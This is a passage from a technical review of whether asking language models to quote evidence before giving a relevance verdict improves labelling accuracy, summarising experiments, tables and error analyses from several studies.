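| Matches TREC's yes/no label, one worker | 65% | 80% |
| Matches TREC's yes/no label, five workers combined | 86% | 92% |
| Agreement between workers (Fleiss' kappa) | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Time per page, experienced workers | 27 seconds | 29 seconds |

Requiring an excerpt was enough to produce these gains, since the researchers ignored the excerpts when they scored the labels. When they kept only the labels of workers who had pasted similar text, accuracy for five workers rose from 92% to 96%. The same filter could work for a panel of models, though that is an extrapolation.

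It's less clear that the main result carries over to models. McDonnell and colleagues argue that asking for an excerpt encourages careful thought and discourages cheating, because finding a plausible quotation for a random label takes about as much effort as labelling properly. A model gains nothing by rushing, so only the first reason could apply to it. The experiment also compared quoting with not quoting, and did not test whether quoting before the verdict works better than quoting after it.

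Some annotation projects had annotators mark text before judging it, or required them to select text for particular grades. In *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (2024), annotators marked the important words in each piece of evidence before deciding whether it supported a claim. In *Fine-Grained Relevance Annotations for Multi-Task Document Ranking and Question Answering* (2020), annotators had to select the relevant text for the two highest grades. Passages that were on the subject but didn't answer the query had a separate grade, "Topic", so an annotator who wanted to grade one higher had to select text in it.

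### What a quotation can add

A model might benefit most at this same boundary between topic and answer, which separates a 1 from a 2 on UMBRELA's scale. *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes evidence-first instructions as a way to make the evidence more prominent in the task, so that it counts for more in the verdict. The paper's tests on three small models had mixed results, and its account describes how models behave without examining what happens inside them.

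A second benefit is that a program can check whether a quotation is genuine. Nayakanti, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Verdicts Without Annotated Evidence*, do this in up to three steps. The program first looks for the exact string in the source. If that fails, it looks again, ignoring differences in spacing and punctuation. If that also fails, it gives partial credit when at least 60% of the quotation's content words appear in one continuous stretch.

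Recent models still make many small copying errors. In that study, models decided whether a contract supported, contradicted or did not mention a statement, and quoted their evidence. On the 1,188 pairs where people had marked evidence, every quotation matched exactly in 77.5% of replies from Google's Gemma-4-31B, 70.9% from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 48.7% from OpenAI's GPT-5.2. A reply with no quotation counted as a failure. GPT-5.2 nevertheless had the most accurate verdicts of the three, so it would be a mistake to choose a labeller on copying accuracy alone, or on verdict accuracy alone if people need to review the evidence.

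Long sources seem to make copying harder. Elbakian and Carton found that GPT-4 failed to return any valid quotation for at most 2% of items on three datasets. On much longer scientific articles, where they used GPT-4 Turbo, the failure rate was 40%.

An exact match shows only that the passage contains the quoted words. If the question is when the bridge opened, a sentence about its collapse would still pass the check. A model could also copy "the bridge opened in June" from "Nobody believes that the bridge opened in June", and that misleading fragment would pass too. Requiring whole sentences prevents misleading fragments but not irrelevant quotations.

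The third benefit is faster human review, because a sentence takes less time to read than a passage. Jarolím, Fajčík and Makaiová (2025), in *Can LLMs extract human-like fine-grained evidence for evidence-based fact-checking?*, cite earlier work in which people judged short, well-chosen extracts faster and no less accurately. McDonnell and colleagues had another group of workers review the first worker's label and excerpt. The reviewers corrected 82% of the wrong labels and introduced no new errors, but each review took 26 seconds, compared with 27 for judging a page from scratch. Reviewers could also see the page and had to explain their decision, which may be why they saved so little time. No group reviewed labels without excerpts, so the experiment doesn't show how much the excerpts helped.

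Quoting evidence also makes wrong acceptances easier to catch than wrong rejections. A reviewer can spot a wrong acceptance from the quoted sentence, but when the labeller wrongly reports "no supporting sentence", the reviewer has to read the whole passage to find the mistake.

Of these benefits, only the extra attention to the answer is a reason to put the evidence first. A program can check a quotation, and a person can review it, just as easily when it comes after the verdict.

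### How it can go wrong

A model that has to fill in an evidence field may quote text that isn't evidence. Nayakanti and colleagues told models to quote nothing when the contract did not mention the statement, but the small model at the centre of their study chose "not mentioned" for only 27% of pairs, when the correct share was 43%. The request for evidence was probably not the main cause, because the model's accuracy was almost the same without it.

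Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026), in *LLMs as Assessors*, considered asking for a relevant excerpt and treating an empty reply as a "not relevant" label. They decided against it because a request for relevant text that may not exist can resemble a trick question. They used separate prompts for labels and excerpts instead. Another option is to make "no supporting sentence" an ordinary reply and include examples of it in the prompt. Elbakian and Carton's prompts had two worked examples for every label, including "no information".

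Models can also quote too much. Saha and colleagues used Wikipedia articles in which people had highlighted all the relevant text for a query. On one of their two collections, the small model Llama-3.1-8B copied more than half of the article in about 81% of cases. A quotation that long does little to direct attention or save a reviewer time.

Sometimes no single sentence is enough. A passage might say that the bridge collapsed on 7 November 1940, and in the next sentence that it had opened just over four months earlier. Together the sentences date the opening to early July, but a labeller looking for one supporting sentence could reject both. This is common in longer texts. Between 31% and 38% of the relevant articles in Saha and colleagues' collections had more than one highlighted stretch. The models were worse at finding relevant text when it was scattered like this. With one set of examples,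 the precision of GPT-4.1 mini's excerpts was 50%, compared with 62% when the relevant text was in one piece.

Tables and images may not contain any sentences. If a table row has "Opened" in one cell and "1 July 1940" in the next, it answers a query about the opening date, yet a model could truthfully reply "no supporting sentence". Much of the evidence in the MultiDocR page images is not in sentences either. A prompt for such pages needs to ask for evidence in another way. TRACE records page numbers and the printed numbers of tables and figures. A program can confirm that a table with that number exists, but not that it contains the answer.

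Paraphrase causes two problems. A model that looks for matching words may miss "Cars first crossed the bridge on 1 July 1940", which answers the query without using the word "open". A model can also reword a sentence while copying it, which makes a good quotation fail the string check. Jarolím and colleagues compared people and models on 186 pairs of Czech or Slovak claims and texts. The people highlighted text on a screen, so they could not miscopy it, but the models had to type it out. One older model, Mixtral 8x7B, produced invalid output for 61.8% of the pairs. Jarolím and colleagues suggest constrained decoding, which can restrict a model to strings that occur in the source.

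An output format can put the verdict before the evidence even when the prompt asks for the opposite order. Labelling programs often require JSON, in which each part of the reply has a named field. If the software that enforces the format sorts fields alphabetically, "answer" will come before "evidence". This problem is hypothetical, but it can be checked for in the raw reply, before a program has had a chance to rearrange the fields. The prompt that Alaofi and colleagues (2025) tested in *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* has a simpler layout, with an explanation followed by the grade on the last line. However, when the verdict comes last, a reply cut off by a length limit will not include it.

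### Other ways to put the evidence first

If a program numbers the sentences in a passage, the model can reply with "2" instead of copying out sentence 2. Kim and colleagues used sentence identifiers in this way. In *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) split essays and other texts into sentences or paragraphs, then had a model work through a fixed checklist and give evidence for its decisions. The type of evidence required depends on the criterion, and a program checks whether each item follows the rule. Numbers may weaken the effect of quoting first, because the model writes only the sentence's number, rather than its text, before its verdict. This is an inference from how models write.

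*SelfElicit* (2025) identifies the important sentences in a passage, inserts markers around each one, and gives the model the whole passage again with an instruction to read the marked sentences carefully. In *SEER* (2025), a test of finding evidence of emotion in text, smaller models could copy text accurately but did not reliably highlight a sentence in place, so it makes sense for a program to insert the markers.

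A stricter method asks for the verdict in a second model call that includes the query and the quotation but not the rest of the passage. *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction* (2026) does this for question answering. Its final call contains only the question and the collected sentences, without any earlier answers or reasoning. For relevance labels, this would prevent a strong topical match elsewhere in the passage from influencing the verdict.

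The drawback is that a sentence judged alone loses its context. The supporting sentence in passage B is "It opened to traffic on 1 July 1940", and a reader who sees only that sentence can't tell what "it" refers to. Elbakian and Carton tested how well models label from evidence alone by giving them sentences that people had chosen. On questions that require several sentences, GPT-4's accuracy was 88.7% with the evidence and the full text, but 82.7% with the evidence alone. On personal attacks in Wikipedia comments, removing the full text raised accuracy from 81.3% to 91.7%. Surrounding text can therefore help or distract, depending on the task. For relevance labels, including the passage's title or the preceding sentence might be a reasonable compromise.

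Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, separate evidence from verdict by locking the evidence. Their procedure, Proof-Before-Preference, has a model compare two summaries of a document in three turns:

1. The model writes notes on the accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency of each summary, and cites the exact text behind each note. It gives no scores or verdict.
2. It scores each summary from 0 to 5 on every criterion, using only the notes, which it can no longer edit.
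3. It combines the scores into a ranking and justifies the result by referring to the notes.

Asking for the evidence first is meant to stop a model from adapting its reasons to an irrelevant cue, such as a tag saying that a language model wrote one of the summaries. In tests on five small open models, the procedure generally made verdicts less sensitive to such cues. Tapwal and colleagues did not test it on relevance labels, but a natural adaptation would be to have the model quote a supporting sentence, lock the quotation, and then have the model grade the passage.

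Tying the grade to the notes also preserves any mistakes in them. If the notes miss the bridge's opening date, the model has to ignore it when grading. The published prompt's output format is also worth checking before reuse, because it lists the verdict before the explanation and has no field for the notes.

### Models that reason before replying

Many newer models generate reasoning before they write the reply, so the verdict is drawn from p(verdict | query, passage, reasoning) even when it is the first word of the reply. A verdict-first reply is still based on evidence if the model found the opening date while reasoning. But if the model has already chosen a label by the time it starts the reply, the sentence it quotes first may only justify that label.

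The order of the quote and verdict in the visible answer therefore probably matters less for these models. This is an inference, and Elbakian and Carton's comparison of the two orders does not test it, because they used GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which have no separate reasoning stage. The instruction to quote first could still have some effect, since the model receives it before reasoning and may start by looking for a sentence to quote.

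A model's written reasoning does not reliably show whether it chose the quotation or the verdict first. Tapwal and colleagues review several studies in which models relied on hints without mentioning them in their reasoning, including one on recent reasoning models. Splitting the task into two calls, with the first requesting only a quotation, guarantees that the quotation is part of the input to the final verdict. However, the model may still judge the passage's relevance while choosing what to quote.

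## What experiments show about quoting before judging

Researchers have rarely changed only the order of quotation and verdict. Elbakian and Carton did so with GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Quoting first made GPT-4 a few points less accurate on most tasks and made no clear difference to Gemini. Researchers have since tested related questions, such as whether requesting a quotation changes the verdict at all, and have mostly found small effects.

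### A direct comparison of the two orders

Elbakian and Carton drew 300 random items from each of five datasets in which people had marked the evidence:

- **MultiRC**: a short text, a question and a possible answer, which is true or false.
- **SciFact**: a scientific claim and an abstract that supports it, contradicts it or has no information on it.
- **WikiAttack**: a Wikipedia comment that is or isn't a personal attack.
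- **Evidence Inference**: a scientific article and a query about whether one treatment raised an outcome, lowered it or made no significant difference compared with another.
- **HealthFC**: a health claim and a medical document that supports it, refutes it or doesn't settle it.

These tasks are close to relevance labelling, because the model compares a text with a short statement or question and looks for the part that decides the answer. But none of them uses a graded scale or draws its texts from a pool of search results, where most passages are irrelevant.

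Each model labelled every item under seven conditions. In two, the researchers asked for only a label, giving either no worked examples or two per possible label. In another two, they asked for a label and a quotation, with the label first in one and the quotation first in the other. In the last three, the model saw the full text plus the evidence that people had marked, only that evidence, or the text with that evidence removed.

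The table compares the three most relevant conditions, all with worked examples. The last column is the share of evidence-first replies in which a program found no valid quotation. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset | Model | Label only | Verdict first | Evidence first | No valid quotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | GPT-4 | 89.3 | 89.7 | 86.1 | 2.0 |
| | Gemini | 89.2 | 88.5 | 87.4 | 2.3 |
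| SciFact | GPT-4 | 84.3 | 87.0 | 83.3 | 0.3 |
| | Gemini | 82.0 | 83.7 | 84.1 | 0.0 |
| WikiAttack | GPT-4 | 77.7 | 79.0 | 74.3 | 0.0 |
| | Gemini | 70.3 | 72.8 | 69.0 | 4.3 |
| Evidence Inference | GPT-4 Turbo | 80.9 | 87.0 | 88.8 | 40.3 |
| | Gemini | 76.7 | 83.9 | 83.1 | 25.0 |
| HealthFC | GPT-4 Turbo | 73.3 | 83.5 | 78.3 | 15.3 |
| | Gemini | 78.7 | 80.9 | 81.9 | 0.3 |

With the GPT-4 models, evidence-first prompting was 3.6 to 5.2 points less accurate than verdict-first prompting on four of the five datasets. The difference was statistically significant on MultiRC, SciFact and HealthFC. With Gemini, no difference was significant. According to the paper's introduction, order does not matter, which is fair for Gemini but makes evidence-first prompting look better than it was for GPT-4.

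Averaged over the five datasets, GPT-4's accuracy was 81.1% when it gave only a label, 85.2% when it gave the verdict before the evidence, and 82.2% when it gave the evidence first. Gemini's averages were 79.4%, 82.0% and 81.1%. Asking for a quotation seems to have helped a little, and more when the quotation came after the verdict.

A quotation written after the verdict can't change it, so a likely explanation for this result is that the request for evidence itself affects the verdict. Before it writes anything, the model has already read the instruction to find evidence. The worked examples also include the evidence for each label, which makes them more informative than examples with labels alone. Elbakian and Carton did not test this explanation.

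The differences between the two orders are also near the limit of what can be detected with 300 items. Both models ran at their default settings, which involve some randomness, so repeating the same prompt would have changed some labels. If two prompts lead to different outcomes on 10% of 300 items, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about 1.8 points, so a gap of 3.6 points is barely distinguishable from chance.

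The experiment also used older models, a GPT-4 version from June 2023 and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 2024. Neither reasons before replying, though many current labellers do. The results are a good reason not to assume that quoting first helps, but they are weak evidence of how it would affect a 2026 model.

### Long documents and missing replies

Requiring evidence helped most on Evidence Inference and HealthFC, which have long documents. Evidence-first prompting raised GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy by 7.9 and 5.0 points over label-only prompting, and Gemini's by 6.4 and 3.2. Verdict-first prompting produced similar gains. Elbakian and Carton suggest that requiring evidence helps more with longer documents, perhaps because there is more text to get lost in.

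Three of these four results come with high failure rates, and the evidence-first accuracies leave out the failed replies. On Evidence Inference, GPT-4 Turbo's 88.8% is 159 correct labels out of 179, not out of 300. Its accuracy on the full sample could be anywhere from 53%, if the other 121 replies all had wrong labels, to 93%, if they all had correct ones. The model may well have found it easier to quote from articles that were easier to label, in which case dropping the failures inflated the score. Some other columns have the same problem, since 83.5%, for example, is not a whole number of items out of 300.

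Gemini's results on HealthFC are easier to interpret because only one reply failed. Quoting first gave 245 correct labels, compared with 236 for the label-only prompt, but a difference of nine is too small to establish whether quoting first improves accuracy.

In search evaluation, a failed quotation should count as a failure of the method, because a labeller that drops its hard cases can look more accurate than one that attempts them all. The gain on long documents, if real, may not carry over to ordinary search passages, which are usually closer in length to a SciFact abstract than to a whole article.

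### Missed, extra and misread evidence

A wrong label after a quotation could mean that the model missed the right sentence, or that it found the sentence and drew the wrong conclusion. To separate these cases, Elbakian and Carton took every wrong label from the evidence-first condition and checked two things: whether the model had quoted most of the evidence that people had marked, and whether it labelled the item correctly when given that evidence. This sorts the errors into four groups:

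- **Missed**: the model did not quote the marked evidence, but gave the right label when it received it.
- **Extra**: the model quoted the marked evidence, but gave the right label only when the researchers supplied that evidence for it. The paper attributes these errors to other text that the model had quoted as well.
- **Misread**: the model quoted the marked evidence, and was still wrong when it received it again.
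- **Unclear**: the model did not quote the marked evidence, and was still wrong when it received it.

These are the numbers of errors for the GPT-4 models:

| Dataset | Missed | Extra | Misread | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 5 | 9 | 17 | 10 |
| SciFact | 5 | 30 | 8 | 7 |
| WikiAttack | 0 | 26 | 46 | 5 |
| Evidence Inference | 5 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| HealthFC | 40 | 7 | 4 | 4 |

On the three datasets with short texts, 136 of the 168 errors came from extra or misread evidence and only 10 from missed evidence. But on HealthFC, 40 of the 55 errors came from missed evidence. Gemini's errors followed a similar pattern, though more of its HealthFC errors were unclear.

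The 30 "extra" errors on SciFact may simply come from GPT-4 quoting irrelevant sentences when the abstract contained no evidence. When GPT-4's label was wrong, its quotations had an average recall of 75% but a precision of only 12%, compared with 77% and 84% when the label was right. It could have quoted the right sentence along with many irrelevant ones. But SciFact also includes claims on which the abstract has no information, and people marked no evidence for those claims. If the recall formula gives full marks when there is nothing to find, a model that quotes an irrelevant sentence and judges that it supports the claim would also get high recall and low precision. The published figures don't separate the two explanations. The second would be a familiar mistake in relevance labelling, like quoting the sentence about the Tacoma Narrows Bridge's collapse as evidence of when it opened.

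Better quotations could improve accuracy considerably on some tasks. GPT-4's accuracy on SciFact was 94.7% when it received the marked evidence along with the full text, and 83.3% when it had to find the evidence first. On HealthFC the figures were 94.7% and 78.3%. Part of the SciFact gain may have come from empty evidence fields, which would hint that the label was "no information". On MultiRC the gain was only 2.6 points, which fits the finding that misreading was the more common problem there.

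### Asking for evidence without changing the order

Three studies from 2025 and 2026 tested whether it helps to ask for evidence in a prompt or to put more emphasis on it. None of them compared quoting before the verdict with quoting after it.

Nayakanti and colleagues had the small model Qwen3.5-9B label 2,091 pairs of contracts and statements with two prompts. One asked for only a verdict, and the other asked for a short explanation first, then the verdict, and quotations last. Accuracy was 75.3% without quotations and 74.7% with them. After the researchers trained the model on correct verdicts, the figures were 89.9% and 89.6%. The gap before training was about 13 pairs. Formatting problems alone could explain it, because a program could not read 25 of the untrained model's replies with quotations, and these counted as wrong. Asking for quotations did not improve accuracy here and barely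 reduced it.

Kim and colleagues tested how the wording of the instruction affects accuracy. They gave three small models claims from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, and paired each claim with a fixed set of numbered sentences. A neutral prompt asked for a label, and an evidence-first prompt told the model to identify the evidence before labelling. Both prompts used the same output format, so only the wording changed. The table gives accuracy with the neutral prompt, then with the evidence-first prompt, for all claims and for each correct label.

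| Model | All claims | Supported | Refuted | Not enough information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 44.0% → 53.0% | 94.0% → 64.1% | 0% → 0% | 38.0% → 95.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.0% → 90.2% | 92.2% → 93.4% | 91.6% → 80.2% | 92.2% → 97.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8% → 61.0% | 70.7% → 74.9% | 10.8% → 10.2% | 98.2% → 98.2% |

The overall effects are mixed. With the evidence-first wording, two of the models correctly labelled more claims as "not enough information" but fewer claims of other kinds (last column). SmolLM2's whole gain came from this shift. Qwen, by far the best of the three, lost more on refuted claims than it gained elsewhere. A similar shift in relevance labels could reduce overrating, which *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) found in all its test settings, but it could also make a labeller reject passages that answer the query.

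The wording did not reliably help the models choose better evidence either. Kim and colleagues scored the selected sentences against the correct ones using F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. F1 rose from 0.60 to 0.62 for Mistral and fell from 0.91 to 0.88 for Qwen.

*Evidence Lock Before Commitment* (Singh, 2026) reports the most relevant recent test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, which both reason before replying, chose the better of two answers in 1,500 comparisons for which people's preferences were known. A third of the comparisons came from FeedbackQA, where the two "answers" were the passages that people had rated highest and lowest for a question, so this part of the test closely resembles relevance labelling.

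One prompt asked for an explanation and then a verdict. A second prompt also asked for criteria and exact evidence from both answers before the verdict. With the second prompt, agreement with people rose from 75.3% to 76.0% for Claude and fell from 75.8% to 75.6% for GPT-5. The 95% confidence intervals for these changes are −0.3 to +1.7 points and −1.1 to +0.7 points, so any effect was probably smaller than two points. Both prompts put the verdict last, so this comparison, too, does not directly test the effect of asking for evidence before the verdict rather than after it.

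No published experiment appears to have compared evidence-first with verdict-first prompting on passage relevance using a 2026 model. Such an experiment would be easy to run with human-labelled passages, a current model, and three prompts that differ only in whether the model must quote evidence and, if so, whether it does so before or after its verdict. Running each prompt twice would show how many labels change by chance.

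The test would need more than 300 passages, though. Suppose exactly one of the two orders gives the right label on 10% of passages. To have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference in accuracy, the test would need about 860 passages, and for a one-point difference, nearly 8,000. The roughly 4,400 labelled pairs in the LLMJudge challenge would be enough for the first but not the second. Passages for the same query tend to produce similar errors, so the real requirements are somewhat higher.

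### Locking the evidence before the verdict

Singh also split the task into two calls, which gave worse results. In the "evidence lock" version, one call noted the strengths, errors and evidence in both answers without choosing a winner. A second call chose the winner from those notes, without seeing the question or the answers. In a three-call version, the model assessed each answer separately and then compared the two assessments.

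| Method | Calls | Agreement, Claude | Agreement, GPT-5 | Tokens written by Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation and verdict | 1 | 75.3% | 75.8% | 1,279 |
| With exact evidence | 1 | 76.0% | 75.6% | 1,864 |
| Evidence lock | 2 | 71.7% | 70.0% | 4,183 |
| Separate assessments | 3 | 67.3% | 69.2% | 6,825 |

The evidence lock lowered agreement with people by 4.3 points for Claude and 5.6 for GPT-5, compared with asking for the same kind of evidence in one call. On the FeedbackQA passages, agreement was lower with the lock than with the plain prompt, by 4.5 points for Claude and 5.9 for GPT-5. The lock also made the verdicts less stable. When Singh swapped the order of the two answers, Claude's verdict changed in 10.9% of comparisons under the plain prompt and 18.9% under the lock. GPT-5's verdict changed in 8.3% and 15.9%, respectively.

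Singh argues that the notes leave out distinctions that the final call can't recover. In a separate analysis, a model compared Claude's explanations with the reasons people gave, and it found the decisive reason in 73.4% of explanations from the plain prompt and 65.2% of those from the lock. Singh's argument is plausible but unproven, because the lock adds a call, freezes the notes and removes the original text, and the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of each change.

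This is a reason for caution about the strict method, in which the second call receives only the query and a quotation. The loss might be smaller for relevance labels, since judging whether one sentence answers a query takes less information than comparing two long answers. A safer design gives the second call both the quotation and the full passage, as Singh recommends for comparisons.

Tapwal and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about locked notes, but they measured something else. In one test, five small models compared two summaries with false author labels and then received the true labels. The models changed their verdicts in 76% to 85% of cases when they had given a direct verdict, and in 5% to 22% with locked notes. In another test, the two summaries were paraphrases of each other, so the right answer was a tie. The models almost never chose a tie when they gave a direct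 verdict, but they did in 82% to 94% of cases with locked notes.

A model that always answered "tie" would score perfectly on both tests. Tapwal and colleagues acknowledge that locked notes produce more ties, and they did not compare the verdicts with people's preferences or give confidence intervals. Their lock was also weaker than Singh's, because the published prompt includes the document and both summaries and only instructs the model to score from its notes. Locked notes may protect a verdict from a misleading label, but that doesn't make it more accurate, and in Singh's test locking the notes made verdicts more sensitive to the order of the answers.

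### Highlighting relevant text in Wikipedia articles

The studies so far used claims, comments, contracts and pairs of answers. Saha and colleagues used ordinary search queries and highlighted Wikipedia articles from the 2009 and 2010 collections of INEX, an evaluation initiative. Together, the collections have 120 judged queries and about 10,300 relevant articles. Researchers can use them to test both whether a model finds an article relevant and whether it finds the same relevant parts as people.

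The labels and the highlights came from separate prompts, so the study tests how good a model's quotations are, but not whether quoting first improves its labels.

Three models labelled articles using the query and a full description of the information need, with no worked examples. The table gives the share of correct labels on the 2009 collection. The irrelevant articles come from three parts of a ranking that combined the results of all participating search systems.

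| Articles | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 90.4% | 61.0% | 56.8% |
| Irrelevant, ranks 1–100 | 30.1% | 77.6% | 80.6% |
| Irrelevant, ranks 400–500 | 41.9% | 85.7% | 86.7% |
| Irrelevant, ranks 700–800 | 47.8% | 88.3% | 89.7% |

Llama labelled nearly everything relevant, including 70% of the irrelevant articles near the top of the ranking. The two OpenAI models labelled about 40% of the articles that people had found relevant as irrelevant. With equal weight on relevant articles and top-ranked irrelevant ones, Llama was right 60% of the time and the other two 69%. The 2010 results had the same pattern. Word matching explains little of Llama's tendency to label articles relevant. For the top-ranked irrelevant articles, the correlation between its probability of "relevant" and a standard word-matching score was only 0.26 to 0.28.

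For the highlights, the prompt included six articles with their relevant text copied out, followed by a new article that people had judged relevant. Saha and colleagues compared the text the model copied from the new article with the human highlights, character by character. The ranges below cover three sets of examples, with every article counting equally.

| Model | Precision, 2009 | Recall, 2009 | Precision, 2010 | Recall, 2010 |
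|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51–56% | 61–71% | 46–52% | 60–70% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 58–62% | 67–81% | 53–61% | 70–84% |

People had not marked about 40% of the text that even the better model highlighted, and the model missed between a sixth and a third of the text they had marked. Over-highlighting was common, but it depended on the examples. With one set, GPT-4.1 mini copied more text than people had highlighted in 72% of the 2010 articles; with another, it copied less in 51% of the 2009 articles.

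Precision fell when only a small part of an article was relevant, especially in long articles. Llama and GPT-4.1 mini were also less precise when the relevant text was scattered. On the 2009 collection, Llama's precision was 47% for scattered text, compared with 55% when the relevant text was in a single stretch.

Saha and colleagues then collected the hardest cases, where neither model had exceeded 20% precision with any set of examples. GPT-4.1 mini averaged 6% to 8% on these, and GPT-4o mini, which had done no highlighting until then, reached 15% to 25%. Almost any third model would look good on cases chosen because the other two had failed, so this gap doesn't show that GPT-4o mini is better at highlighting. GPT-4o mini's own improvement is a fairer result. Examples in which the relevant text took up a small share of the article raised its precision from 25% to 34% on the 2009 cases and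 from 22% to 29% on the 2010 ones.

GPT-4.1 mini labelled 39% of the relevant articles from 2009 as irrelevant. When prompted to highlight the relevant text in the same articles, it reported that there was none in at most 7% of cases, and in 0.4% with one set of examples. It therefore copied out "relevant" text from many articles that it would have labelled irrelevant. The highlighting prompt described the task as finding relevant text, and its examples all contained some, which probably made the model more likely to highlight something.

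The extra highlights were a good thing in this experiment because every article was relevant, but most passages in an ordinary pool are not. Saha and colleagues did not ask for highlights from irrelevant articles, so their experiment does not show how many false quotations such a prompt would produce. If a labeller quotes something from nearly every passage and bases its verdict on the quotation, quoting first could make overrating worse. This risk is another reason to include examples whose correct reply is "no supporting sentence".

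### Whether a quotation is genuine, well chosen and influential

The words a model quotes may appear in the passage but not be the ones people would pick. Even if people would pick the same sentence, it may have had no effect on the model's verdict. The quotation's accuracy, its agreement with human choices, and its effect on the verdict therefore need separate tests.

A string search can confirm that a quotation appears in the source, and the copying errors it finds are often small. Saha and colleagues found that 70% of GPT-4.1 mini's excerpts had fewer than ten characters that did not come from the article, and 89% had fewer than a hundred.

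Comparing a model's choice of evidence with people's is harder because people disagree about evidence as well as relevance. Jarolím and colleagues had two people highlight the smallest part of a text that supported a claim. The word-level F1 between their highlights was 48 out of 100. Two open models, Qwen3-14B and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, scored 56 and 55 against one of the two sets of highlights. These scores cover only replies with valid quotations. Every model also matched the highlights made in one annotation tool better than those made in the other. Still, a score of 55 is about as much agreement as anyone could expect on this task.

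The number of quotations also affects the score. In the contract study by Nayakanti and colleagues, people marked about two pieces of evidence per pair, while the untrained Qwen model usually quoted one. Its quotations had 83% precision and 35% recall, for an F1 of 0.49. GPT-5.2 also scored 0.49, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.59. A model that quotes only one good sentence will score badly on recall, even if that sentence is all a reviewer needs.

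A model can also quote a different sentence from the one a person marked, and that sentence may work equally well. On HealthFC, Elbakian and Carton found 150 items for which GPT-4 Turbo had quoted little of the marked evidence. When they removed the marked evidence and asked for a label again, the model was still right on 103, so the documents evidently had other usable evidence. Asking a person whether the quoted sentence answers the query is therefore a better way to audit a labeller's quotations than comparing them with another person's highlights.

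Influence on the verdict is the hardest of the three to establish. Removing the evidence that people had marked in SciFact abstracts reduced GPT-4's accuracy from 84.3% to 63.3%, so the model does depend on that evidence. But people chose the evidence, and the prompt did not ask the model for quotations, so the result doesn't show that a sentence the model has quoted affects its label.

In the contract study, learning to judge also seems to have improved quoting. Nayakanti and colleagues trained Qwen on verdicts without quotations, and the F1 of its quotations rose from 0.49 to 0.56. They attribute this to the change in its verdicts. The model is supposed to quote nothing when it decides that the contract does not mention a statement, so when training corrected a wrong verdict of this kind, the model also supplied a quotation.

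A model can also identify evidence correctly and still give a verdict that ignores it. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) tested four language models on 150 claims for which the evidence pointed both ways and the correct label was "conflicting". The models chose one side on 21% to 48% of these claims, even though the prompt described the label in detail and included three examples of it. Xu then asked the models, in a fresh conversation, whether the evidence was materially two-sided. The two models that gave usable results identified the conflict in about two thirds of the claims on which they had chosen one side. Having a model break the problem down before its verdict reduced these errors but left a substantial share, and some of the reduction came from calling one-sided evidence conflicting.

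To test directly whether the quotation affects a relevance label, a program could change the quotation and leave the passage alone. Suppose a model has quoted "It opened to traffic on 1 July 1940" and answered yes. The program could remove the verdict, replace the quotation with "no supporting sentence", and have the model continue the reply. If the answer is still yes, the quotation did not decide it. Repeating this over several hundred passages would show how often the written evidence matters, at least for models whose partly written replies can be edited.

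## How closely model labels match human labels

Asking a model for a quotation usually changes its labels only slightly. How often those labels match human ones depends heavily on the number of grades, the choice of passages and the people who supply the reference labels. The rate of agreement between model and human labels is therefore most informative when compared with the rate between two people on the same passages, but few studies measure both.

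### Early results

Faggioli and colleagues ran one of the first comparisons of model and human relevance labels in 2023. According to Mansour and colleagues, it found that the two sets of labels produced similar rankings of search systems, but that individual labels agreed only modestly.

Later κ values vary widely, partly because the tests differ. Microsoft's best prompt for Bing reached 0.64 with yes/no labels on a sample rich in relevant documents, while no entry in the 2024 LLMJudge challenge scored above 0.286 on a four-grade scale.

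How closely the labels match human labels also depends on the model. *Does UMBRELA Work on Other LLMs?* repeated the UMBRELA tests and found that the open model DeepSeek V3 did about as well as GPT-4o, which the original work had used. Llama-3.3-70B did slightly worse, and smaller models did worse still.

Mansour and colleagues report that when GPT-4o and the TREC assessor disagreed in these early tests, the UMBRELA team sometimes found GPT-4o's label more accurate. The team attributed these cases to unreliable assessors or the lack of a clear description of what the searcher wanted.

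On the TREC 2019 passages, Keller and colleagues measured a κ of 0.41 between gpt-oss-120b and the official labels, well above the 0.11 to 0.19 for the academics in the study by Parry and colleagues. The academics had a harder test, with most of the easy rejections left out, so comparing the two results can't establish whether the model or the academics are closer to the assessors.

### The TREC 2025 relevance-judgment task

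In 2025, TREC's RAG track added a task in which research groups submitted relevance labels instead of search results. Upadhyay and colleagues report 36 submissions from five groups, although their results table lists 37. They compared the submitted labels with those of NIST's assessors for 22 of the track's long, multi-part requests, on the scale from 0 to 4 that counts sub-topics.

The organisers produced 22 of the submissions. In some, a model graded passages with a version of the UMBRELA prompt. In others, the model first listed sub-topics of the request and then used the list to grade passages. The table gives κ between the model's labels and the human labels for both methods. "Low", "medium" and "high" are settings for how much the model reasons before it replies.

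| Model | No list | Own list of sub-topics |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, low | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| gpt-oss-120b, medium | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| gpt-oss-120b, high | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| gpt-oss-20b, low | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| gpt-oss-20b, medium | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| gpt-oss-20b, high | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3-30B Instruct | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.15 | 0.14 and 0.19 (two submissions) |
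| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.15 | – |
| GPT-5 | – | 0.10 |

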